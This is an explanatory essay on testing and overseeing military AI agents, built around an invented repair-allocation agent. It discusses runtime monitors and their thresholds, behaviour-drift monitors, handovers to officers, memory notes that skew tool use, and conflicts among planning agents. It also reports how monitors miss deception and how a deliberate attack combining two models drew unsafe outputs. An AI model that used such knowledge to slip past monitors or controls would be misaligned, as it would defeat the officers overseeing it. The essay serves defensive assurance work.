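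Their engineers begin with a hazard, such as a self-parking car that fails to detect a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes through a fault tree. They attach measurable conditions to each cause, including rain, fog, lighting, the sun's angle and the car's speed. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. The network also represents how completely the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain the model is, and how adequately it was tested. While the car drives, the software enters the conditions it observes and recalculates the probability that the detector is working properly.

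For the allocation agent, the staff might judge that a review is sound with probability 0.99 if the plan is current and 0.60 if it is not. Five minutes after the last confirmation, they might put the chance that the plan has changed at 1 per cent, which gives a confidence of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.986. After 50 minutes, with a 10 per cent chance of a change, confidence falls to 0.951. This decline is gradual, whereas under a fixed limit a confirmation 59 minutes old still counts as fully valid.

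Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran their network in a driving simulator, where it computed confidence scores as the car drove and a script changed the weather. They report no rates of missed departures or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the network can compute scores during a drive but not that low scores precede failures. Experts supplied the initial probabilities, and they know much more about rain and cameras than a staff would know about an agent's errors in war.

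They also use simulation records to learn more precise limits, and their example shows why somebody should review those limits. Under some lighting and visibility conditions, one rule puts any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is light enough. The two rules therefore contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather.

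### Temporal rules over learned representations

Some conditions, such as a blocked road, are easier to see in a picture than to express in numbers. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a trained vision model to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. An engineer supplies reference pictures of a condition. The monitor treats the condition as present if the distance between the current embedding and the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold.

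Temporal logic then combines these judgements over time. In one example, a robot must always leave an object ungrasped. The distances from the reference pictures in four consecutive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the last exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the rule fails at the fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object. A headquarters could write a similar rule that a road must stay clear until M7 arrives.

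Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold either by balancing missed detections against false ones on labelled recordings, or by conformal calibration, which limits the misses. In conformal calibration, engineers find the largest distance at which the condition truly held in each calibration run, and sort these values. With 99 runs and a tolerated error of 5 per cent, they take the 95th smallest value as the threshold. A new run then has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within that threshold whenever the condition holds, provided it comes from the same process as the calibration runs.

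In a simulation where a vehicle had to reach a goal, conformally calibrating the threshold raised recall, the share of true events detected, from 0.83 to 0.93. It lowered precision, the share of detections that were correct, from 0.87 to 0.79. For every 100 moments at the goal, the monitor therefore missed 7 instead of 17, but its false detections rose from about 12 to about 25.

Loosening the threshold makes the monitor catch more blocked roads if the reference pictures show a blocked road, but accept more blocked roads as clear if they show a clear road. An engineer who wants few missed departures should therefore calibrate on pictures of the danger.

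On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two other monitors. Its scores ranged from 0.593 to 0.961, so its reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another. On recordings of real robots it scored 0.813, while a model that answers questions about images scored 0.390. That comparison covered only five episodes, and in one of them the method got the order of events wrong because different phases looked alike. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret the distances that trigger its alarms, so an officer who receives an alarm because a distance reached 0.427 would still have to look at the road to understand it.

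### Monitors of the agent's own behaviour

Other monitors check for changes in the agent's behavior. MI9, a 2025 framework that Richard and colleagues describe briefly, adapts statistical process control, the method factories use to detect when a machine starts producing unusual parts. It measures how far the agent's tool use and sequences of reasoning events have moved from a baseline.

One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* is the usual share of calls to a tool, *q* is the recent share and *m* is their average, then

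JSD = ½ ∑ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ ∑ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The sums run over all the tools. The result is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common. Suppose the allocation agent usually makes 60 per cent of its calls to read data, 30 per cent to propose moves and 10 per cent to order them. If the shares change to 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the divergence is only about 0.05, although the share of movement orders has tripled. Testers can interpret this figure only after running the agent many times under fixed conditions to see how much the divergence normally varies. MI9 also uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values and could show, for instance, whether the agent now tends to make more calls in each cycle.

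Richard and colleagues give no error rates for MI9. They report that Shukla found that monitors with adaptive thresholds detected four kinds of anomaly, including goal drift and sudden rises in cost, faster than those with fixed thresholds. Because an adaptive threshold can adjust to a slow decline, they recommend pairing it with a fixed reference. One of their interviewees described a system that logs the agent's tool calls and scores them against rules and risk indicators, and that has to trade off speed, accuracy and cost.

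A behaviour monitor would be little help at 14:20, because the agent is behaving as it always does and the danger comes from the attack having moved. It may also raise an alarm when an agent responds properly to an emergency, because the agent's behaviour has changed. These monitors can detect a faulty or compromised agent, but they cannot replace a check on the conditions themselves.

### Conditions that nobody can read directly

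No instrument measures whether an enemy is deceiving the headquarters. A monitor can only look for signs of it, such as a support area's reports disagreeing with aerial photographs. Suppose the staff think there is a 1 per cent chance that the reports are false. The two sources would disagree 60 per cent of the time if the reports were false, and 5 per cent of the time if they were honest. After a disagreement, Bayes' theorem gives

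P(false | disagreement) = (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.11

An 11 per cent chance of deception is a good reason to telephone the support area, but probably not to stop the whole repair effort. Agreement between the sources would lower the chance from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If the enemy can also place decoys for the aerial camera, false reports may disagree with the photographs no more often than honest ones do. Agreement would then leave the chance at 1 per cent.

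The enemy controls the rates in this calculation, as with planted instructions, so testers cannot estimate them with any confidence. Conformal calibration has the same weakness. A monitor is therefore a supplementary safeguard against deception, and the cap on companies in transit still limits the damage when every sign looks normal.

### Stopping a car and stopping a machine that cannot stop

Under the driving standard SAE J3016, the goal of a car's fallback is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. A level 3 system can ask a person to take over, and that person must be ready to do so. A level 4 system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without anyone's help. It may stop in its lane or leave traffic first.

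The word "minimal" is relative, since a car that stops in a motorway tunnel is still in danger. Stopping usually helps because a stationary car can do little harm by itself and other drivers can go round it. Many other machines have no comparable state to fall back to. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a "minimum risk strategy", which may be a set of behaviours instead of one final state.

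The right strategy depends on the machine and on why it left its domain. An underwater vehicle that sinks too deep can rise to its permitted depth, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the conditions around it. A drone blown out to sea must recognise that its usual landing may put it in the water. A satellite that has lost contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the earth and listen for commands. Sometimes nobody is available to take over, and continuing autonomously is the safest option left.

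Switching from manual to autonomous operation while outside the domain is one of the boundary crossings that Hawkins and colleagues examine, and it should never happen. If the allocation agent's software restarts after a crash, it must therefore not issue orders until the monitor has checked every condition.

### Freezing, advising or handing over

A headquarters cannot pull over, because the war continues while the agent waits. The agent could freeze the last approved plan, drop to giving advice only, or hand its task to an officer. The effect of each depends on what has gone wrong:

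| Departure | Freeze the plan | Give advice only | Hand over to an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed is stale | Usually tolerable for a few hours | The advice is as old as the feed | The officer can telephone the support areas |
| The staff bring an attack forward | The plan may already be wrong | Useful once somebody corrects the plan | Necessary for companies on the road |
| The enemy may be deceiving the staff | May preserve a plan that the enemy has shaped | Repeats the deception | Helps only if the officer has a separate source |
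| The agent behaves unusually | Stops further orders | Risky until somebody finds the cause | Necessary, without relying on the agent's notes |

Freezing is fast because the gate can refuse all new orders at once. For maintenance moves, it also does little harm. If M7 can repair 12 vehicles a day, leaving it idle in the wrong area for six hours delays three repairs. The same pause in an agent that routes ammunition convoys could leave the guns without shells. A headquarters should therefore consider how much harm a pause would do when it chooses roles for agents, which is partly why moving repair companies is a good candidate.

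"Freeze" also needs an exact meaning for orders already under way. M7 may block a road that the attacking force needs whether it continues to Area 3 or halts. The envelope could let companies finish their moves unless an officer cancels them, but the officer then needs to hear about M7 within minutes.

Restricting the agent to advice removes its power to issue orders but keeps its knowledge available. This suits departures where the information is sound but the stakes have risen, as in the last hours before an attack. It is a poor response to bad information, because the officer would make the final decision using the same bad information as the agent.

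Handing over brings in knowledge that the agent lacks, but it takes the longest. I would use the three in sequence. The gate freezes new orders immediately. The monitor then shows the officer which condition failed, where each company is and which orders are outstanding. Nobody decides whether the agent should continue to advise until the officer has acknowledged this information. If the officer doesn't acknowledge it, the freeze stays and the alarm goes to a second officer.

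This sequence also makes clear who is in charge. Hawkins and colleagues warn that uncertainty about who has authority during a handover can lead to unexpected actions. If the agent could still issue orders while the officer was taking over, both might send a company to Area 3, or each might assume the other had done so.

### What the officer can be expected to do

Taking control is much quicker than understanding the situation. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car after taking over. At 100 km/h, the car would travel nearly a kilometre in that time. An officer taking over from the allocation agent has to learn the state of ten companies, four support areas and a changing plan. The driving figure cannot be converted into an estimate for that task, but it suggests that the time until an officer first touches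 the controls is the wrong thing to measure.

A headquarters could measure how long an officer needs to take over by staging departures without warning. The officer would have to say where the companies are, which orders are outstanding and what should happen next, and the testers would record the time until all the answers were correct. By the earlier trial-count formula, 59 trials that each succeed within 15 minutes, with no failures, would support a claim that at least 95 per cent of such handovers succeed in that time. The trials would need many officers at different hours, because testing one officer 59 times would mostly measure the effect of practice.

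Research on other kinds of automation suggests that officers may have difficulty taking over. Richard and colleagues cite work by Endsley and Kiris showing that people who only monitor a system detect failures later, take in information more passively and need time to reconstruct what is happening. Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but reduces situation awareness and worsens recovery from failures. An officer supervising a more capable agent may therefore have to take over less often but be less ready to do so.

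Officers also get less practice for the same reason. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people who rarely take over lose their skills, and that handovers tend to come in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal. Officers could stay in practice by allocating repair companies by hand during some watches, but the headquarters would then lose some of the agent's benefit.

Richard and colleagues report that in studies of people supervising ships and other remote or multiple systems, the time available to take over was consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people did so, and often mattered more than experience. Supervision also gets worse when one person has to monitor several machines under time pressure. A watch officer might manage one allocation agent comfortably but fail with five, particularly if a single jammed network made all five raise alarms at once.

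Better explanations help only some of the time. Richard and colleagues found that showing people more about a system tends to improve their awareness and performance, but that some displays add mental work. An explanation can also increase overreliance by making a recommendation sound more plausible. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who does not understand a safe action may override it and make matters worse. For example, an officer might cancel a sensible move because the monitor's message does not mention that a road is closed.

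Routine approval is harder to detect than a slow takeover. In Richard and colleagues' force-allocation scenario, the agent's output determines how many proposals each officer must review, and officers have the least time when operations are busiest. Approval rates rise both when the agent improves and when approval becomes a habit. If 2 proposals in 100 are bad, an officer who rejects exactly those two and one who rejects two at random both approve 98 per cent.

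Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Testers could also insert proposals they know to be bad, with the gate set to block them even if the officer approves. If officers reject 12 out of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 60 per cent of bad proposals, but with so few trials the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The share may be lower in ordinary service, because officers who know about the test are likely to read more carefully during it.

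None of this is evidence that an officer can supervise an agent in command. Richard and colleagues name human supervision as the largest gap in testing such systems, but none of their ten assurance claims covers it, because the evidence would have to come from studies of people, which lie outside the test documents they reviewed. Assessing it would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, since nobody can judge whether an officer relies on an agent too much without knowing how often the agent is right. The researchers conclude that, until there are criteria for adequate awareness, workload and time to intervene, a promise of human oversight rests only on an operator being present.

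## When the evidence stops applying

When the chief of operations signs the allocation agent's envelope, the test results describe the agent in service. A month later, they may no longer describe it, even if the envelope is unchanged and no monitor is raising an alert. The agent may have accumulated notes, something it connects to may have changed, or it may have started working alongside other agents.

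### Notes from the last watch

Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the surrounding sea for a group of warships and passes it from one watch to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that at 02:00 the agent picks up a slow radar contact near a strait, infers from its speed that it is a fishing boat, and writes "fishing boat" in its notes. The officer who takes over at 04:00 sees a fishing boat on the display, next to ships that somebody has identified, with nothing to mark it as a guess. During this second watch, the agent treats its note as an established fact, so it finds no gap in the picture and stops querying sensors about the contact.

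The configuration records still list the tested version, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the agent as it was when tested, but the agent could then no longer carry the picture from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment outside the military that shows how strongly stored notes can affect an agent's use of tools. It used 105 scenarios from fields such as healthcare, finance and law, each requiring a single tool call. Eight models made each call with no memories, with neutral memories of the user's private life, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the test is whether this leads the agent to choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before it merges a large product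 catalogue.

The researchers measured the share of important settings that changed from the value the model chose without memories to a worse one. Depending on the model, this share was 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories and 38 to 83 per cent with the irrelevant traits.

A headquarters should not expect rates this high, because Dabas and colleagues used a language model to refine each scenario over four attempts and make the effect as large as possible. They did not estimate how often it happens in practice. Some of the effect came from words that the memories shared with the request or the tool's settings. When they swapped the memories between scenarios to remove these matches, the effect fell to 85 per cent of its original size in one model and 41 per cent in another. Three common memory systems did not prevent the problem. They often stored a preference as a general instruction, without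 its context, much as the ship's agent lost the fact that "fishing boat" was a guess.

The defences helped only partly. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its share of worse settings from 50 to 33 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when the memories were neutral. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the benchmark, where private life and work had nothing in common. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Notes in a headquarters would mostly resemble the harder cases, because they all concern the same war. For a setting that matters, a gate is safer than a filter. If the movement function could choose between a quick and a full route check, the gate could require the full one.

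Correcting a bad note is also difficult. If an officer learns that the fishing boat is actually a patrol boat, the old label may survive in a summary, in another agent's copy, or next to the new label with nothing to show which is right. Richard and colleagues argue that a correction has to reach everything that depends on the note in time to matter. The staff could instead restore the memory to an earlier approved state, but the agent would lose anything it had correctly learned since. To trace what depends on a note, the software must record the source of each note when writing it. Richard and colleagues say systems in service rarely do this.

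### New tools, feeds and units

The example envelope expires if anyone changes the agent's tools or sources, but this rule works only for changes that somebody declares. Suppose the owners of the readiness database start filling in missing reports with estimates from another AI model. The database keeps its name and format, and its time stamps stay current. Every condition in the envelope still holds, although the testers tested the agent only on reports that people had written.

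New units can have a similar effect. If a brigade joins the force, the gate will stop the agent from moving the brigade's own repair companies because they are not on the list. But the brigade's broken vehicles still enter the readiness data, so the agent's ten companies serve a larger force than in any test. The agent stays inside the envelope but has to make harder choices than it did in testing.

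Even a declared change can invalidate more evidence than people expect. Suppose the agent makes five calls in each review, each to one of three tools, which read data, propose a move or order one. There are 3⁵, or 243, possible sequences. Adding a fourth tool, for ordering spare parts, raises the number to 1,024, so the agent that the testers examined could have produced fewer than a quarter of them. Most of the new sequences are probably harmless, but the testers cannot tell which ones from the old results.

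### Three planners and one bridge

Plans that each respect an envelope can conflict when combined, like the repair companies and ammunition convoys that could block the same road. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a planning agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents and merges their answers. Each answer may be sound on its own but assume a different position for the force or a different timetable.

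Suppose the supply planner expects a brigade to cross a river and sends its fuel over a bridge at 06:00. The strike planner expects the brigade to stay on the near bank and proposes destroying the same bridge at 05:00 to hold back enemy reserves. The collection planner keeps a drone over the bridge until 08:00 to see whether those reserves use it. Each plan passes its own checks because the convoy is on an approved route, the bridge is a permitted target, and the drone stays within its airspace. If the headquarters carries out all three, the strike cuts off the brigade's fuel and leaves the drone watching a destroyed bridge for three hours.

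Testing the planners separately cannot reveal this conflict. If each of the three planners can produce 20 plans, testers can examine all 60, but the plans can combine in 8,000 ways. Staff officers used to catch some of these conflicts by talking to one another. Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when an agent takes over coordination.

A headquarters could restore part of the check by making each planner state its assumptions in fixed fields, such as the time, the place and the expected position of each unit. Ordinary software could then detect that one plan destroys a bridge an hour before another uses it. It would miss conflicts that no field records, such as two plans that need the same engineer in different places at the same time.

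### Seven results out of ten

After an agent joins a group, testers need to distinguish any resulting change in performance from the group's normal variation. Richard and colleagues report that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the variation between runs. The original paper supports a more limited conclusion.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, set out to compare two ways for agents to share records of failed attempts. They used a customer-service benchmark and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran 100 tasks twice under each arrangement. A third arrangement had no sharing. The shared record was empty on the first attempt at a task, so any difference between the arrangements on that attempt should have been due to chance.

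In the first round, one sharing method and the arrangement without sharing differed by 10 percentage points. The two sharing methods differed by 18 points, which was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the 10-point gap fell to zero and the 18-point gap became 3 points in the opposite direction. With both rounds combined, the gap between the sharing method and no sharing was 5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12. The upper limit for the gap between the two sharing methods was about 15 points.

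They then listed ten published gains from coordination, taken from eight papers. Seven were below 12 points, one was between 12 and 15, and two were larger. But those papers used other models and tasks, and one measured similarity between texts instead of success. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy did not measure the noise in any of the ten original settings, and say that any of the gains may be real. Noise also varied in their own smaller trials: it was close to zero for the same model on airline tasks, but with a stronger model on the first benchmark the gaps ranged from about 3 to 20 points. The list is a good reason to measure noise, but it does not show that seven designs failed.

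Their sample-size calculation is more useful to a headquarters. Suppose a group of planners succeeds in half of its scenarios and a new agent raises this to 55 per cent. Testers would need about 1,000 scenarios, each run with and without the new agent, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a 10-point improvement would take about 250. A new agent that made the group 5 points worse would be just as hard to detect, so a small trial that finds "no significant change" is weak evidence that the change was safe.

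### Normal variation and a frozen copy

The same problem arises when testers ask whether one agent has drifted. They first need to establish a baseline by running the agent many times on the same task with its model, tools and starting memory fixed. They can then keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, replay a sample of real inputs through it, and compare its orders with those of the agent in service.

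Suppose thousands of replays show that two frozen copies of the allocation agent order different moves in 10 per cent of reviews. In 200 recent reviews, the agent in service differs from a frozen copy in 16 per cent. If the reviews are independent, chance would usually move the figure by about 2 points, so a 6-point excess probably reflects a real change. Over 50 reviews, chance would move it by about 4 points, and the same excess would be weak evidence of a change. The agent reviews the force once an hour, so collecting 200 reviews takes more than eight days.

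A real change in behaviour may also be a good one. If the commander closed Area 2 last week, the agent in service should have a record of this that the frozen copy lacks. Testers could give a second frozen copy only the notes that an officer has checked. If the second copy behaves like the agent in service, the checked notes probably explain the change. If it behaves like the first copy, something else has changed the agent's behaviour, and the unchecked notes are the obvious place to look. Richard and colleagues describe a more general version of this test, in which testers vary the contents of memory and hold the tools and surroundings constant.

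Replay can fail when an agent chooses its own sources, because the recording contains only what the agent in service requested. If the frozen copy requests a different report, the recording won't include it. The headquarters could save every source at the time of each review, which takes more storage but lets the copy make its own choices. Richard and colleagues present both methods as candidates and say that neither has a published trial in command and control.

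### Reopening an approval

A measured change in behaviour could trigger a new approval even if nobody has touched the software. Richard and colleagues cite a proposal of this kind modelled on aviation and nuclear power, where periodic reviews re-examine a plant during its working life. They say the main obstacle is that nobody has established how much change should require a new approval.

A sensitive trigger would cause many unnecessary approvals. If the headquarters tests for drift every week and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, an agent that never changes will trigger an average of 2.6 new approvals a year. Twenty such agents would trigger about one a week, and the staff would probably start approving them without much thought. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found an 18-point gap that later vanished, which suggests repeating the comparison before reopening the approval.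 In the meantime, the agent could be limited to giving advice.

Adding or replacing an agent should reopen the approval of the whole group because, as Reid and colleagues write, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Richard and colleagues cite both this work and an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. When attacked separately, each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figure does not predict how often planners would fail together by accident. The experiment does show that testers have to attack the assembled group as well as its members.

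Repeating every test after every change would be slow, so the assurance case should show which claims a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels that link each claim to its evidence and to any monitor that watches its assumptions. When a monitor detects a violation, or confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 95 per cent, the software reopens the claim and attaches the log.

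After an update to the system, an analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide what to redo first, based on how critical each claim is and how much new evidence would cost. If the allocation agent were given a new model, engineers would have to reassess the claim that the agent rarely proposes harmful moves. The proof that the gate rejects unlisted units would remain valid, because the gate would be unchanged.

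So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment, and they demonstrate it on a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their software automatically rewrites part of the assurance case when the results of one verification tool change, but engineers have to link the other tool's results by hand. The runtime updates have been designed but not built. They would depend on the same monitors as before, so if no monitor detected a false report, the claim would stay marked as valid.

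### Changes approved in advance

Some changes are predictable enough to approve in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which authorise a limited range of modifications so that the manufacturer does not need a new decision for each one. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea.

For an agent, such a plan would have to state what may change, which tests the new version must pass, and what happens if it fails. A plan for the allocation agent might look like this, with invented limits:

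| Change | Approved in advance? | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Add a maintenance company to the list | Yes, up to two | Tests of the gate with the new unit code, and simulated reviews with the larger force |
| Replace a feed with one that has the same content and format | Yes | 299 clean replays, plus staged delays and contradictions |
| Replace the model | No | New tests of behaviour, departures and handovers |
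| Let another agent use the same roads | No | Tests of both agents together |
| Allow moves closer to an attack | No | A new case for the wider envelope |

The example envelope now expires after any change of this kind, so its author would have to add the two approved changes as exceptions. The plan also needs a limit on how many changes can accumulate. Five optional changes, each safe on its own, allow 32 configurations, and testers may have tried only six of them, the original and the five with a single change. A rule could require a full test after every second change.

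A change plan covers only changes that somebody chooses to make, so it cannot cover notes the agent will write later or new attempts at deception by the enemy. The closest equivalent for the agent's memory is a limit on the age of its notes. If testers have examined the agent only with notes up to two weeks old, the software should delete older notes or stop the agent from issuing orders.

### Widening the envelope in steps

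An envelope that never grows may keep an agent in a job too small to justify its cost. Aviation has long expanded limits in steps. Test pilots begin well inside the range of speeds engineers expect to be safe. At each speed, the engineers measure how quickly vibrations in the wings die away and compare the result with their prediction. They allow a higher speed only if the two agree and the trend leaves enough margin.

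This works because a theory connects one speed to the next and weakening damping usually gives some warning. No comparable theory predicts how an agent will behave four hours before an attack from its behavior six hours before. Clean results inside the old limit are therefore weaker evidence about the next step for an agent than for an aircraft.

Autonomous ships are probably a closer comparison. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) expect most of them to mix autonomous operation with remote or direct control for now, sometimes switching during a voyage. They recommend building up the safety evidence in stages and gradually widening the ship's operating limits. Trials up to mid-2025 had mostly stayed within limited envelopes, with a separate safety argument for each vessel.

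Their approach demands more rigorous evidence as the possible harm grows and as the AI gains control. It distinguishes AI that can make automated decisions within a safety function from AI that only supports one. By the same logic, letting the allocation agent order a type of move it previously only proposed is a large increase in its control, even if the model and the moves stay the same. While an officer approved each proposal, the record showed how well the agent and the officer worked together. Before the agent acts alone, testers need to know how many of its proposals the officer rejected and whether the gate would have stopped those.

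Suppose the commander wants to let the agent move companies up to four hours before an attack instead of six. The agent can first run in shadow, stating what it would order under the wider limit while the gate still enforces the old one. Each attack provides two hourly reviews in the new period. If the force attacks every three days, a month provides 20 reviews. Even if all are clean, they bound the rate of harmful moves no lower than 14 per cent. Supporting a 1 per cent limit would take 299 clean reviews, which means 150 attacks over about 15 months.

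Simulation has to provide most of the evidence for a step like this, and the shadow reviews check whether the simulation is realistic. The testers also need new evidence about departures and fallback. At the new limit, an officer who takes over has four hours to correct a bad move before the attack instead of six, so a company that needs five hours to return can no longer get back in time. The envelope should also state what would reverse the step, such as one harmful move or a failed handover.

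### When the commander needs more now

Pressure to skip steps is likely to be greatest when there is the least evidence. During an offensive, the staff may be too tired to allocate units by hand, and the commander may ask to have the agent move screening units as well. Policy also adds pressure. Barker and colleagues note that Britain's Strategic Defence Review treats autonomy and AI as essential to its defence objectives, and they say autonomous ships have been slow to arrive partly because assurance methods have not kept up.

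Operational need is a legitimate reason to accept more risk. Richard and colleagues separate the testers' judgement of the evidence from the decision to field a system, which also depends on need, cost and schedule. If exhausted officers are sending units to the wrong places, an agent with little evidence behind it might be the safer choice. But the offensive makes the agent more useful without making its errors rarer, so need should not count as evidence of how the agent behaves.

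A commander who decides to go ahead could sign a temporary exception stating what the tests do not support, why waiting would be worse, and when the permission ends. Suppose it lasts 72 hours and nothing goes wrong. Even if the 72 hourly reviews were independent and each was a real test, they would rule out only failure rates above about 4 per cent. If the commander wants to make the exception permanent, the testers should still require the evidence they would have required before the offensive.

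### Who signs, and for how long

Testers can describe the remaining uncertainty, but the authority to accept it normally belongs to someone outside the test organisation, here the chief of operations. At the earlier bound of 0.00129 harmful events per cycle, a chief who signs for 30 days accepts an average of up to 0.93 harmful events. The chief should see that number and a list of what it leaves out.

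The United Kingdom's main policy for adopting military AI safely and responsibly is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. Barker and colleagues say it sets high-level requirements for governance, ethics and safety, and describe it as a first step towards making AI assurance part of defence procurement and operations. The Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires a safety case, but the version current in mid-2025 did not address AI. Barker and colleagues judged that detailed methods for deriving safety requirements for AI components were still underdeveloped.

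High-level policy cannot determine how many days one agent's approval should last, and US weapons directive 3000.09 probably does not apply to this agent. So the approving authority has to choose the expiry date and be able to defend it.

The approval should expire as soon as any of the evidence behind it stops applying. If testers examined the agent with two weeks of notes and the software does not delete older ones, a 30-day approval is too long. The approval should also lapse when its owner leaves. A new chief of operations who takes over on day 12 has not accepted the agent's risks and may not know about an exception the previous chief signed. In a coalition, each nation needs to name its own owner, because connecting the systems can make it unclear which authority is responsible for which decision.

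Software should enforce the expiry, since a busy headquarters can overlook a date in a document. The gate could refuse new orders once the approval lapses, and warn the staff a week before so that the agent does not stop in the middle of a battle. If the new evidence is not ready in time, the agent can still propose moves as long as its advice is sound, but an officer has to order them.
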